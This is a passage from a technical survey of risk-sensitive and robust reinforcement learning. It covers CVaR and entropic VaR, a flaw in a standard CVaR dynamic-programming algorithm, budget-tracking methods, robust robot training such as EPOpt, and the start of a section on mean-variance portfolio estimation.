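CVaR covers any error in the probability over a single step, but only an increase of less than a fifth over a thousand steps. This is because bad luck averages out over a long run, while a wrong probability adds to the loss at every step. Static CVaR is therefore best suited to errors that affect only a few steps of a run, and poorly suited to a constant bias, such as a motor that is always weaker than its specification.

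Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) uses a different budget, which handles constant errors somewhat better. EVaR is the worst expected cost over all distributions of runs whose KL divergence from the nominal distribution is at most log(1/α). Grand-Clément shows that this divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the budget limits an average over runs rather than every run.

Suppose that the grid-world vehicle makes random moves with probability 0.10 instead of 0.05. Over 46 moves the divergence is 0.95, well within EVaR's limit of 2.21 for α = 0.11. The CVaR set at the same α excludes this error, because a run with seven random moves becomes more than 15 times as likely and the limit is 9.1. The expected cost may still be below CVaR, but this is no longer guaranteed. EVaR is at least as cautious as CVaR at the same α, but the divergence exceeds its limit too after about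 107 moves.

### The same α for every route

For a given α, the ambiguity set is the same no matter how much data the nominal model is based on. At α = 0.11, we can expect the set to match the real errors only if we have reason to believe that no run is more than 9.1 times as likely as the model implies.

The set also depends on the policy. Where the model contains a lot of randomness, the adversary has many probabilities to change, and where the model is deterministic, it has none. CVaR can therefore favour an option that looks safe only because nobody has studied it. Suppose a driver has taken one road three times, and the trip took 10 minutes each time. Records of a thousand trips on another road show 9 minutes on 950 of them and 20 minutes on the other 50. A model that copies these frequencies gives the following values at α = 0.1:

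| | Expected time | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Road with 3 recorded trips | 10 | 10 |
| Road with 1,000 recorded trips | 9.55 | 14.5 |

A risk-neutral driver takes the well-known road, and a driver who minimises CVaR takes the little-known one. If an accident blocks the little-known road on one trip in five and makes the journey take 60 minutes, the road's true expected time is 20 minutes. A driver who has tried it three times has about a 50% chance of having seen no accident. Minimising CVaR is meant to guard against bad luck, but here it makes the driver more exposed to a wrong model.

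An ambiguity set based on the data would be different for the two roads. At 95% confidence, three trips without a blockage are consistent with blockages on up to 63% of trips, while a thousand are consistent with blockages on at most 0.3%. To use either figure, the driver would still have to think of a blockage as a possibility and guess how long it might last.

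## A two-state problem that a standard CVaR algorithm gets wrong

Chow and colleagues used their own algorithm to compute the cautious route on the obstacle map. They presented it as the first to find globally optimal policies for static CVaR in non-trivial MDPs, and other researchers built on it for years. In 2023, Hau and colleagues used a two-state problem to show that the algorithm can overstate the best achievable CVaR, no matter how precisely it is run. CVaR can still be read as protection against model errors, because that interpretation concerns a fixed policy and does not depend on the algorithm.

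### Why one number per state is not enough

Ordinary dynamic programming summarises everything that can happen after a state in one number. One number is enough for expected values, because the mean of the total is the average of the means from each next state. CVaR has no such rule, as the problem from Hau and colleagues illustrates.

A run starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the decision-maker chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a lottery that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The run then ends. The aim is to achieve the best static CVaR at α = 0.5.

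With the lottery, the worst half of all runs contains every −50 (probability 0.2) and some of the 10s (probability 0.3), so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. With the sure 0, the worst half is all the runs through A, so CVaR is 0, which is the best achievable.

Suppose a program stores only the CVaR at level 0.5 of the outcome in A, which is −20 for the lottery. A guaranteed payment of −20 has the same CVaR in A, but the CVaR of the whole run is −20 with the payment and −14 with the lottery. No formula can produce both values from the same stored number. The correct calculation for the lottery uses the CVaR in A at level 0.4, because 40% of the runs through A are among the worst half of all runs. That share depends on the action in A and on what B pays.

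### Carrying the risk level along

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler found a formula that uses the right level for each state. For a fixed policy, with p(s) the nominal probability of state s, it is

CVaR_α(R) = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) · CVaR_y(s)(R | s), where y(s) = α · ζ(s)/p(s).

An adversary replaces each probability p(s) with ζ(s), which is at most p(s)/α, and y(s) is the share of runs through s that count as part of the tail. In the example, α and p(s) are both 0.5, so the level y(s) in each state equals its new probability ζ(s). If the policy takes the lottery, the adversary gives A a probability of 0.4, and the formula yields the correct value, 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14.

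Chow and colleagues added the current level y to the state and let the policy choose its action at each level. For returns, their equation is

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(s, a, s′) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) }.

The adversary's weights ξ must average 1 and may not exceed 1/y. Since y can take any value between 0 and 1, the program stores V at a finite number of levels and interpolates y · V between them. On the obstacle map it used 21 levels and took about two hours. Chow and colleagues made four main claims for the method:

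- The equation has a unique solution, which equals the best static CVaR for every starting state and level.
- A policy that follows this solution and updates y after every step is optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history.
- The interpolation error vanishes as the levels get closer together.
- A single calculation provides the optimal policies for all values of α.

The solution is indeed unique, and the calculation converges to it. But the solution need not be the best static CVaR.

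### How the answer becomes 4

In state A, the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0 at every level. The lottery's CVaR at level y is −50 for y up to 0.4 and 100 − 60/y for larger y, so the lottery is better when y exceeds 0.6. The algorithm records the better action at each level and then lets the adversary choose ζ, the probability of A. The table shows the resulting value of the whole run.

| Probability of A | Sure 0 | Lottery | Better of the two |
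|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column, 0 for the sure payment and −14 for the lottery. The algorithm instead takes the lowest value in the last column, which is 4. No policy achieves a CVaR of 4, because a policy must choose an action in A before the adversary responds. If it chooses the sure payment, the adversary sets the probability of A to 1. The algorithm rules out that response because it allows the decision-maker to switch to the lottery afterward.

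In symbols, the algorithm swaps a maximum and a minimum:

max over π of min over ζ = 0, but min over ζ of max over π = 4.

Chow and colleagues make this swap in one line of their optimality proof, without arguing that it is valid. Letting the players randomise doesn't help here, although it makes the two sides equal in many games, because the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs. Tossing a fair coin between the two actions in A gives −7.

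The second expression is never smaller than the first, so any error from the swap makes the predicted return too high, which is a bad direction for a method meant to prevent disasters.

A finer grid does not help either. With only the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, interpolation raises the program's answer to 5. Adding more levels lowers it only to 4, which is the answer when the program uses every possible level.

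### A wrong choice as well as a wrong number

In this problem the two actions tie at 0.6, the level the adversary chooses, so the algorithm may still pick the certain 0 by luck. Hau and colleagues therefore give a second problem, in which B yields 200 and A offers three options: 0 for certain, a small gamble that yields −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a large gamble that yields −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 otherwise.

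At α = 0.5 the algorithm predicts a CVaR of 100 and picks either the sure 0 or the large gamble. Both actually have a CVaR of 0. The small gamble has a CVaR of 50, because the worst half of its runs consists of a quarter that lose 100 and a quarter that receive 200 from B. The algorithm never picks the small gamble because, at every CVaR level within A, one of the other two options has at least as high a CVaR. Maximizing nested CVaR at 0.5 also fails to select it, because its nested value in A is −100 and that of the other options is 0.

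Hau and colleagues also show that the loss from choosing the wrong action can be arbitrarily large, and that the error can occur at any α between 0 and 1. The error affects several later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Some methods that combine CVaR with an ambiguity set, covered in a later section, reuse the faulty step. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, May 2023) still described convergence to a globally optimal policy as proved. The crash counts from the obstacle map remain valid because they measure how the computed policy performed.

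### Fixed policies, VaR and entropic VaR

The formula from Pflug and Pichler remains correct when the action in each state does not depend on the level. Only the adversary then has a choice to make, so there is no order of choices to swap. Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the method passes any test on a fixed policy. Simulating the computed policy many times and comparing the CVaR of its returns with the algorithm's prediction exposes an inflated prediction but doesn't find a better policy.

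VaR escapes because its formula contains a maximum where CVaR has a minimum:

VaR_α(R) = max over ζ of min over s of VaR_y(s)(R | s), with y(s) as before.

VaR is the highest target that the return misses with probability at most α. The decision-maker, rather than an adversary, divides this allowed probability of failure among the states. In the first problem at α = 0.3, the lottery misses a target of 10 in 20% of all runs, so using the allowance in state A gives a VaR of 10. The sure 0 misses that target in half of all runs and has a VaR of 0. Because the decision-maker chooses both the action and the division, the two maximisations can be done in either order. The remaining minimum over states doesn't affect this, because the policy can choose its action separately in each state. Hau and colleagues use this to build a correct dynamic programme for VaR.

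Decomposition works less well for entropic VaR (EVaR), which limits the adversary's KL divergence, than for CVaR. In 2022 Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed an EVaR decomposition that updates levels by the same rule, but Hau and colleagues prove that it fails even for a fixed policy. Suppose two equally likely states pay 1 and 0, there are no decisions to make, and α = 0.75. The decomposition gives 0.333, but the true EVaR is about 0.140. Since a level cannot exceed 1, the rule caps each state's new probability at p(s)/α, a cap that EVaR does not have.

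Hau and colleagues derive a corrected formula that allows the levels to vary separately within a joint KL budget. It evaluates fixed policies correctly, but optimising with it runs into the same swap as CVaR. A safer route starts from the definition

EVaR_α(R) = max over λ > 0 of { entropic value of R at λ + (log α)/λ }.

A planner can find the policy with the best entropic value for each λ and then keep the best result, which again involves only maxima.

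### Three demands on the risk level

Godbout and Durand looked for the cause of the error in policies whose actions depend on the level. Such a policy has a true CVaR, which comes from reweighting whole runs, and a value in the algorithm, which comes from reweighting one step at a time. They prove that the value is never below the true CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when one can assign a level to every partial run, for some worst-case weighting of the runs, so that three conditions hold:

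- The level starts at α and ends at α times the weight of the complete run.
- At each step, the average of the possible next levels, using the nominal probabilities, equals the current level.
- The policy, given the assigned level, chooses the action that the run contains.

Each of these conditions is easy to satisfy alone, but they can conflict. In the three-option problem at α = 0.5, the algorithm may return a policy that takes the sure 0 in A at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble at higher levels. In the algorithm, the adversary's best response is to leave the probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5, the policy takes the sure 0, and the value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100. But the true worst half is all the runs through A. Each has a weight of 2, so the first two conditions require a level of 1 in A. At that level the policy would take the large gamble, which contradicts the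 third condition.

Godbout and Durand give one such policy that doesn't have this problem. It takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above, and the sure 0 below 0.5. Its value equals its true CVaR of 50, which is the best possible CVaR. The algorithm does not select it because another policy has an inflated value of 100.

They also disprove the claim that one policy can be optimal for every starting level. The table gives the true CVaR of each option in the same problem, with the best in bold.

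| Starting α | Sure 0 | Small gamble | Large gamble | Level in A under the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **0** | −100 | −200 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | **50** | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 66.7 | 100 | **133.3** | 0.5 |

All three starting levels lead to level 0.5 in A, but each requires a different action there. So no rule based only on the state and the level can choose correctly for all three, whatever algorithm computes it. Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each α. They still see practical value in risk levels, which are easy to put on a grid because they lie between 0 and 1. However, it remains open whether every policy has an equivalent version whose value is correct.

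### Tracking the reward instead

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had already published a sound method in 2011. It uses the threshold formula from the first section instead of the adversary:

max over π of max over z of { z − (1/α) · E(max(z − R, 0)) }.

Both operations are maxima, so the planner can fix z first and look for the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below it. This is an ordinary expected-value problem once the state includes a budget b, which starts at z and falls by each reward received. Wang, Kallus and Sun give the equations for runs of fixed length without discounting. With W for the smallest expected shortfall,

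W(s, b) = min over a of E[ W(s′, b − r) ], and W(s, b) = max(b, 0) at the end of the run.

In the three-option problem at α = 0.5, the best threshold is z = 200. In state A, the expected shortfall below z is 200 for the sure 0, 150 for the small gamble and 200 for the large one. In state B it is zero. The method therefore picks the small gamble and correctly gives its CVaR as 200 − (1/0.5) × 0.5 × 150 = 50.

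When the model is known, one table of W serves every starting level α, because the equations for W do not contain α. Only the last step, the choice of z, has to be repeated for each α. Godbout and Durand, by contrast, describe reward tracking as limited to one starting level. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best thresholds are 0, 200 and 600, which lead to the sure 0, the small gamble and the large gamble respectively. The budget distinguishes the three cases that share a risk level of 0.5.

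Tracking the budget makes the state space larger. The budget can take as many values as there are possible reward totals, and its range depends on the problem. Rounding the rewards keeps the number of values manageable, but the rounding errors can add up. If the program rounds each reward to the nearest 0.01, the total over 100 steps can be off by up to 0.5. This error disappears as the grid gets finer, unlike the error in the risk-level method.

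Caution also makes learning slower when the model is unknown. Wang, Kallus and Sun scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and add up the learner's shortfall from the best possible CVaR over K runs. For a problem with S states and A actions, their algorithm keeps this total to about √(SAK)/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. If returns have a continuous distribution with a density bounded away from zero, the bound improves to about √(SAK/α), and no algorithm can beat that rate in the worst case. Even at the better rate, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires ten times as many runs for the same average shortfall.

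### One method for several risk measures

The same argument works for any risk measure that is itself a maximum over a threshold. *Optimized certainty equivalents* (OCEs), which *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) attributes to Ben-Tal and Teboulle, have the form

OCE(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }.

One can think of b as the amount counted as certain and u as the value of the uncertain remainder. The utility u is concave and never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero. If u has a kink at zero, 1 lies between the slopes on the two sides. The last column of the table gives the largest |u(x)| for x between −1 and 1, which affects how hard the measure is to learn when returns lie between 0 and 1.

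| Measure | Utility u(t) | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | min(t/α, 0) | 1/α |
| Entropic risk | (1 − exp(−λt))/λ | (exp(λ) − 1)/λ |
| Mean-variance | t − ct² | 1 + c |

The mean-variance entry, t − ct², gives exactly the mean minus c times the variance. Because this function decreases once t exceeds 1/(2c), it meets the conditions on u only if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c). Keeping u constant beyond its peak restores monotonicity and gives the corrected mean-variance rule from the section on the linear controller.

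In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) prove that for every OCE there is a starting budget from which the best risk-neutral policy in an MDP with the budget added to the state attains the best static OCE in the original MDP. The enlarged MDP gives a reward only at the end, equal to u(total return − starting budget). Existing risk-neutral algorithms can therefore do most of the optimization, and they don't need to learn how the budget changes because the rewards determine it.

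One version of the method uses algorithms that explore by assuming good outcomes where data are scarce. Its total loss over K runs is at most the risk-neutral algorithm's regret bound multiplied by the scale in the table, plus any error in the optimistic estimates. The scale is 20 for CVaR at α = 0.05 and about 29 for entropic risk with λ = 5. The other version uses policy gradients. Wang, Liang and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and with discrete rewards, it converges to the best policy and each update improves a lower bound on the OCE. Both versions learned the optimal policy in a small test problem where every policy that ignores the history is suboptimal.

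They also warn against a popular shortcut that learns the distribution of the remaining reward and always takes the action with the best risk value for that reward. This method can fail to converge because it does not correspond to any Bellman equation.

A planner who uses an OCE as a nested risk measure needs no budget. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove that a learner with a simulator can solve this nested problem to any desired accuracy only if u is finite for every possible loss. CVaR meets this condition, and their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/α². The worst possible outcome is also an OCE, but it fails the condition because its u is minus infinity for every loss. However many samples the learner draws, a disaster may be too rare to appear among them.

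## A hopping robot trained on many simulators

The exact methods in the previous section need a small model and a value for every state. A robot's positions and speeds are continuous, and its designer may know its weight or the grip of the floor only roughly. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) handles both difficulties by training one neural network on many simulators and learning only from the worst runs.

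### Keeping the worst tenth

The simplest way to use many simulators is domain randomisation, which draws new physics for each training run and maximises the average return over all the draws. EPOpt adds a selection step. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical parameters from a distribution that expresses the designer's beliefs about the robot.
2. Run the current policy once in each of the 240 simulators.
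3. Keep the runs with the worst returns, up to a share ε, and discard the rest.
4. Improve the policy on the remaining runs with a standard policy-gradient method.

At ε = 0.1 the policy learns from 24 runs per round, and at ε = 1 the method is plain domain randomisation. The policy does not observe the physical parameters, so a single policy has to work in all the simulators.

Training was unstable when ε was small from the start. Policy gradient makes the actions from successful runs more likely, and the worst runs contain few successes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the runs for the first 100 rounds and on only the worst share for the next 100.

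### Results for the hopper

The hopper is a simulated robot with three joints that earns rewards for moving forward and staying upright. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. During training, the torso mass varied between 3 and 9, with an average of 6. Floor friction, joint damping and joint inertia also varied, each within its own range. The table shows returns over a grid of test conditions.

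| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average physics | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Many simulators, all runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Many simulators, worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Many simulators, worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

These scores are dated, since the networks had only two layers of 64 units and learning algorithms have improved a great deal since 2016, but the comparison between the rows is still useful. Varying the physics nearly doubled the mean. Training on only the worst tenth of runs then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rose much less, so the robot still did badly in some conditions. Using only the worst twentieth barely raised the 5th percentile further and lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile, perhaps because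 each update then relied on only 12 runs.

In a separate test, policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. A policy trained with EPOpt on varying masses hopped well at almost every mass tested.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also fixed the mass at 6 in all the training simulators and varied the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied in training. Reweighting the training simulators cannot explain this, since none of them had a different mass. As on the obstacle map, guarding against one kind of error seems to have helped with another.

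EPOpt can also correct a wrong initial guess about the robot. After each run on the target robot, it gives more weight to simulators that fit the recorded movements well. In one test, the target's mass and friction were far from the initial guess. EPOpt found a policy that hopped without falling after five runs on the target, and a good one after eleven. Learning without a simulator would have taken more than 20,000 runs. However, the target was itself a simulator, so some setting of the parameters matched it exactly.

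### Bad luck or a bad simulator

The objective in the EPOpt paper is the average expected return over the share of simulators where that return is lowest. The algorithm instead keeps the individual runs with the lowest returns. A run can go badly because its simulator is difficult or because the robot had bad luck in an easy one, and one run per simulator isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

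The distinction can change the choice of policy. Suppose there are ten equally likely simulators and two gaits. With gait A, the robot has a 10% chance of falling in every simulator, and it earns 0 if it falls and 100 otherwise. With gait B, the reward depends only on the simulator. It is 95 in nine of them and 50 in the tenth.

| Objective, α = 0.1 | Gait A | Gait B | Better gait |
|---|---|---|---|
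| Mean | 90 | 90.5 | B |
| CVaR over all runs | 0 | 50 | B |
| CVaR over the simulators' expected returns | 90 | 50 | A |
| VaR over the simulators' expected returns | 90 | 95 | B |

EPOpt's algorithm is designed to optimize the quantity in the second row, but its written objective is the quantity in the third. The third row suits a robot that will run thousands of times, since gait A then averages 90 whichever simulator is right. The second suits a robot that a single fall would destroy. Once measurements have identified the right simulator, gait B's outcome is predictable, but with gait A the robot still falls in one run out of ten.

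For the hopper, the difference is probably small. With the finished policy, the 10th percentile of returns within a simulator was almost the same as the mean, so most of the variation came from differences in physics between simulators. Where luck matters more, a designer could run the policy several times in each simulator and rank the simulators by their average returns. With ten runs each, a budget of 240 runs would cover only 24 simulators, and each average for gait A would still have a standard error of about 9.5 due to luck.

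Some methods combine the two kinds of risk on purpose. Rigter applies a single CVaR to the total return and adds the agent's current beliefs about the model to the state, so that the policy can learn about its surroundings during a run. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, instead use one layer that gives more weight to bad next states and another that gives more weight to simulators in which the policy does poorly. They argue that plain domain randomisation treats all simulators alike, which can make policies inefficient or too cautious. Their layers do not fully separate luck from model error either, because the next states in the first layer come from several simulators.

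### Bad runs from a learned generator

EPOpt can only train on bad runs that happen to occur, but *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, AD-RRL, that generates them. AD-RRL uses a single simulator with fixed physics and trains a diffusion model on the recorded runs. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic sample through many small corrections. Each sample is a ten-step stretch of movement that begins in a recorded state. A second network predicts the stretch's return, and at every correction AD-RRL shifts the sample to lower the predicted return. The policy trains on the resulting stretches and then collects new data in the simulator.

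The shifts are meant to be small enough that no run becomes more than 1/α times as likely, which is CVaR's limit. With N corrections, each may contribute a factor of up to (1/α)^(1/N). The proof establishes this bound only at the centre of each shifted normal distribution, but the factor keeps growing further out. With a single correction and α = 0.1, for example, the shift is 2.15 standard deviations. A sample at the new centre becomes ten times as likely, but one three standard deviations below the old centre becomes more than 60 times as likely.

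The shifts are instead bounded in KL divergence. Each correction adds at most log(1/α)/N, so the total is at most log(1/α), the budget of entropic VaR. This budget applies to ten steps at a time, not to a whole run, and resets for each new ten-step stretch.

The five standard test tasks were a hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah", a reaching arm and a pole balanced on a cart. The table gives returns under the training physics for three of them, with standard errors. PolyGRAD, the method AD-RRL builds on, doesn't steer its generator toward bad runs.

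| Method | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,358 ± 187 | 4,126 ± 247 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,489 ± 457 | 3,879 ± 626 |
| Domain randomisation | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,385 ± 589 | 2,429 ± 559 |

The experimenters then changed masses, friction, gravity or motor strength without retraining. In most of these tests AD-RRL matched or beat every alternative, including PolyGRAD on the hopper. Its performance fell under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart. The paper's explanation is that the generated runs are difficult but plausible under the training physics, so they rarely resemble runs under very different physics. When the competing methods that learn without a model received twice as much data, one of them, which trains against the worst physics in a set, overtook AD-RRL on the walker.

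The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative because it shares most of its design with AD-RRL. The domain-randomisation policies used a different learning algorithm and trained on a very wide range of physics, with the hopper's friction anywhere from 0.1 to 3.0, which may have hurt their performance. They took half an hour to train on a laptop, while AD-RRL took almost four days on a data-centre graphics processor. None of the tests used a real robot.

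### Percentiles over models

An older line of research considers doubt about the model alone and averages out the luck within each model. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, treat the kernel P as random. Their method, percentile optimisation, looks for the policy with the highest return that it can promise with a given confidence:

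max over π and y of y, subject to Prob( J(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α.

J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under kernel P, and the probability reflects the designer's beliefs about P. The best y is the VaR of the expected return across models. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that such a guarantee is useful in practice because, if y is too low, the people responsible can gather more data or choose another strategy before deploying anything.

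Like VaR, the promise has the weakness that it does not depend on how far returns can fall below it. In the example with two gaits, percentile optimisation at α = 0.1 chooses gait B with a promised return of 95. The choice and the promise would be the same if the tenth simulator returned −1,000 instead of 50.

Percentile optimisation is also NP-hard, so *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* approximates it with a robust MDP. The worst-case return over a set that contains the true kernel with probability 1 − α is a safe lower bound, but it is usually too low, as with the likelihood region in the storm example. The ideal set for one fixed policy would leave out exactly the models in which that policy does worst, but a set chosen in advance has to work for every policy.

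### Which measures allow dynamic programming

Robust MDPs with rectangular sets are easy to solve because dynamic programming works for them. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which other measures of model risk have this advantage. In their framework a risk measure ρ is applied to the expected return J(π, P), with P random. Dynamic programming works if the value of a policy that takes action a in state s satisfies

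V(s) = ρ( Σ P(s, a, s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] ),

where ρ again covers the uncertainty about P, and if the best achievable values satisfy the same equation with a maximum over policies.

They consider two ways for the kernel to be random. A static kernel is drawn once and stays fixed, like the mass of a robot. A resampled kernel is drawn afresh at every step. Their theorems assume the following:

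- The measure is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the probabilities of the different returns and not on which model produces which return. CVaR, VaR and entropic risk all qualify.
- The measure is either monotone, so that a higher return in every model never lowers the value, or continuous in the Wasserstein distance.
- The equation must hold in every finite MDP in which the unknown probabilities are independent between states and the possible kernels form a convex set, which has no gaps.

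The restrictions in the last condition make the requirement easier to meet, and robust MDPs would fail it without them. Very few risk measures meet the requirement even with these restrictions.

| Assumption about the measure | Static kernel | Resampled kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Worst case, best case | Worst case, best case, mean |
| Continuous | None | Mean |

The equation fails for the mean when kernels are static, because a run reveals information about its kernel. Benyamine and colleagues illustrate this with a process that earns 1 at every step until it stops. It continues with an unknown probability X, drawn once uniformly between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.5. For a given X the expected return is 1/(1 − X/2), and its average over X is 2 · log 2, or about 1.386. Putting this value into the right-hand side of the equation gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386 ≈ 1.347 instead. The equation uses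 the original average of 0.5 for X at every step, but a process that has already continued several times probably has a high X. If X is resampled at every step, past steps carry no information about the next X, and the equation gives the correct value, 1.333.

The proof for the other measures first uses small MDPs to show that ρ must have two properties. Doubling every return must double the value, which rules out entropic risk. The value of a sum of independent returns must also be the sum of their values, which rules out CVaR. For a return spread evenly between 0 and 1, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.25. The CVaR of the sum of two such independent returns would therefore have to be 0.5, but it is 0.667, because the two are seldom both low.

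A known theorem then shows that a monotone measure with the second property is a mixture of entropic measures with different degrees of caution. The doubling property leaves only mixtures of the worst case, the mean and the best case. Finally, requiring the value of a product of independent non-negative returns to equal the product of their values leaves only the worst case, the mean and the best case, each on its own. For example, an even mixture of the worst case and the mean gives 0.25 for the return between 0 and 1, so the product of two such independent returns should be worth 0.0625, but the mixture gives 0.125.

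The result concerns methods that store one number per state. It does not rule out adding information to the state, as the budget methods in the previous section do for static CVaR. It also does not rule out gradient methods such as EPOpt, which improves its policy directly from sampled runs and does not need the equation to hold. But the best policy may depend on the history, and a gradient method that searches only among policies without memory would then miss it. A third option is to give up law-invariance and use a nested measure. It is unknown whether finding the best policy for CVaR or entropic risk over models is computationally hard.

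### One measure for outcomes and another for models

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, nest two risk measures, an inner one for the randomness of outcomes and an outer one for doubt about the model. Their introductory example is a policymaker who wants to help the poorest 5% of earners but is unsure of the income distribution.

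Suppose two income distributions are equally likely. The poorest 5% earn 10,000 each in one and 20,000 each in the other, and everyone else earns more than 20,000 in both. A single CVaR at 0.05 pools the two distributions and gives 15,000. An inner CVaR at 0.05 with an outer CVaR at 0.5 gives 10,000, the income of the poorest 5% under the less favourable distribution.

In an MDP, Han and colleagues apply both measures at every step. For costs, the equation is

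V(s) = min over a of β( ρ_P( c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ).

The inner measure ρ_P evaluates the next state under one kernel P, and the outer measure β evaluates the results across kernels. Both are coherent. The equation holds because the objective is defined one step at a time, but this definition also treats a fixed but unknown kernel as if it could change at every step. Caution builds up as in other nested measures. With CVaR at 0.5 inside and 0.6 outside, the adversary can make a bad next state up to 1/(0.5 × 0.6) = 3.3 times as likely at each step. The bound on the number of observations needed grows by the square of this factor, about 11.

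The learner updates its distribution over kernels after every batch of data. As this distribution narrows around the training environment, the outer measure has less effect. Han and colleagues prove that the learner's values come within a chosen tolerance of the optimum for that environment. The outer measure therefore guards against having too little data, but offers no lasting protection if the deployment environment differs from the training environment.

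Han and colleagues' main test is a betting game. The agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and can bet that the next count will be higher, bet that it will be lower, or not bet. A correct bet wins 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in training and between 0.3 and 0.9 in deployment. They trained the agents for 2,000 steps. After every 100 steps, they recorded the worst average cost over a range of deployment probabilities and averaged it over 50 training runs.

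An outer CVaR at 0.6 led to lower deployment costs than an outer mean in every comparison. When the inner measure was CVaR, both versions usually did better than an earlier nested CVaR method; otherwise, they usually did better than ordinary Q-learning. Standard robust methods, which plan for the worst kernel in a fixed set, did worse when the deployment probabilities stayed close to 0.6. All the methods performed similarly when the range was wide. The choice of outer measure did not change the policy the agent eventually reached, so the outer CVaR helped only earlier in training.

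The inner measure has a more lasting effect. The best risk-neutral policy bets on a higher count after five heads and on a lower count after seven. At the training probability of 0.6, these bets gain 0.27 and 0.24 on average, but the first loses 0.25 if the probability is really 0.5, and the second loses 0.30 if it is 0.7. The best policy for an inner CVaR at level 0.5 makes neither bet. Here its caution about bad luck also protects against a moderately wrong model, since all its bets still gain on average when the probability is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. It does not protect against a very wrong model, since at a probability of 0.4 the policy's bet on a higher count after four heads loses 0.27.

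In a second test, on managing a shop's stock, caution and robustness led to different decisions. The risk-neutral policy refills the stock to 8 units once it falls to 2 or fewer. With an inner CVaR at 0.5, the policy reorders earlier, at 4 or fewer, but still refills to 8. A robust policy with a KL ambiguity set also reorders at 4 or fewer but refills only to 7, because the worst-case distribution of demand changes the best stock level. The outer CVaR again improved performance when demand differed from the demand used in training.

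Han and colleagues also hedged two stock-index options using Chinese market data. Both versions of their method used the mean as the inner measure. The version with an outer CVaR lost 401 yuan on one option and 190 on the other, while the version with an outer mean lost 96 and 99. Both versions lost less than the standard Black–Scholes hedge, which lost 455 and 253. Extra caution about the model increased losses here, but the two options covered nearly the same twelve months, so the test provides little more than one independent observation of the market.

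## A mean-variance portfolio built from estimated returns

The trainers of the hopping robot could run it under many versions of its physics, but an investor has only one record of past returns. In Markowitz's model, the investor divides wealth among N assets. Write w for the vector of weights, which add up to 1, μ for the assets' expected returns and Σ for the covariance matrix of the returns. The investor solves

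min over w of wᵀΣw, subject to wᵀμ ≥ τ,

where wᵀΣw is the portfolio's variance and τ is a target return. Maximising the mean minus c times the variance gives the same portfolio when c matches the target. Nobody knows μ or Σ, so in practice the investor inserts estimates from past returns.

### Small errors and extreme weights

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an early version of an article published in 2009, gives an example with two assets. Each has an expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20% a year, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the mean-variance formula puts 635% of wealth in the first asset and −535%, a short position, in the second. The investor would expect this portfolio to earn 14.4% a year, but its true expected return is 8%, the same as any other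 mix of the two, and its volatility is 25.9%, compared with about 20% for the equal split.

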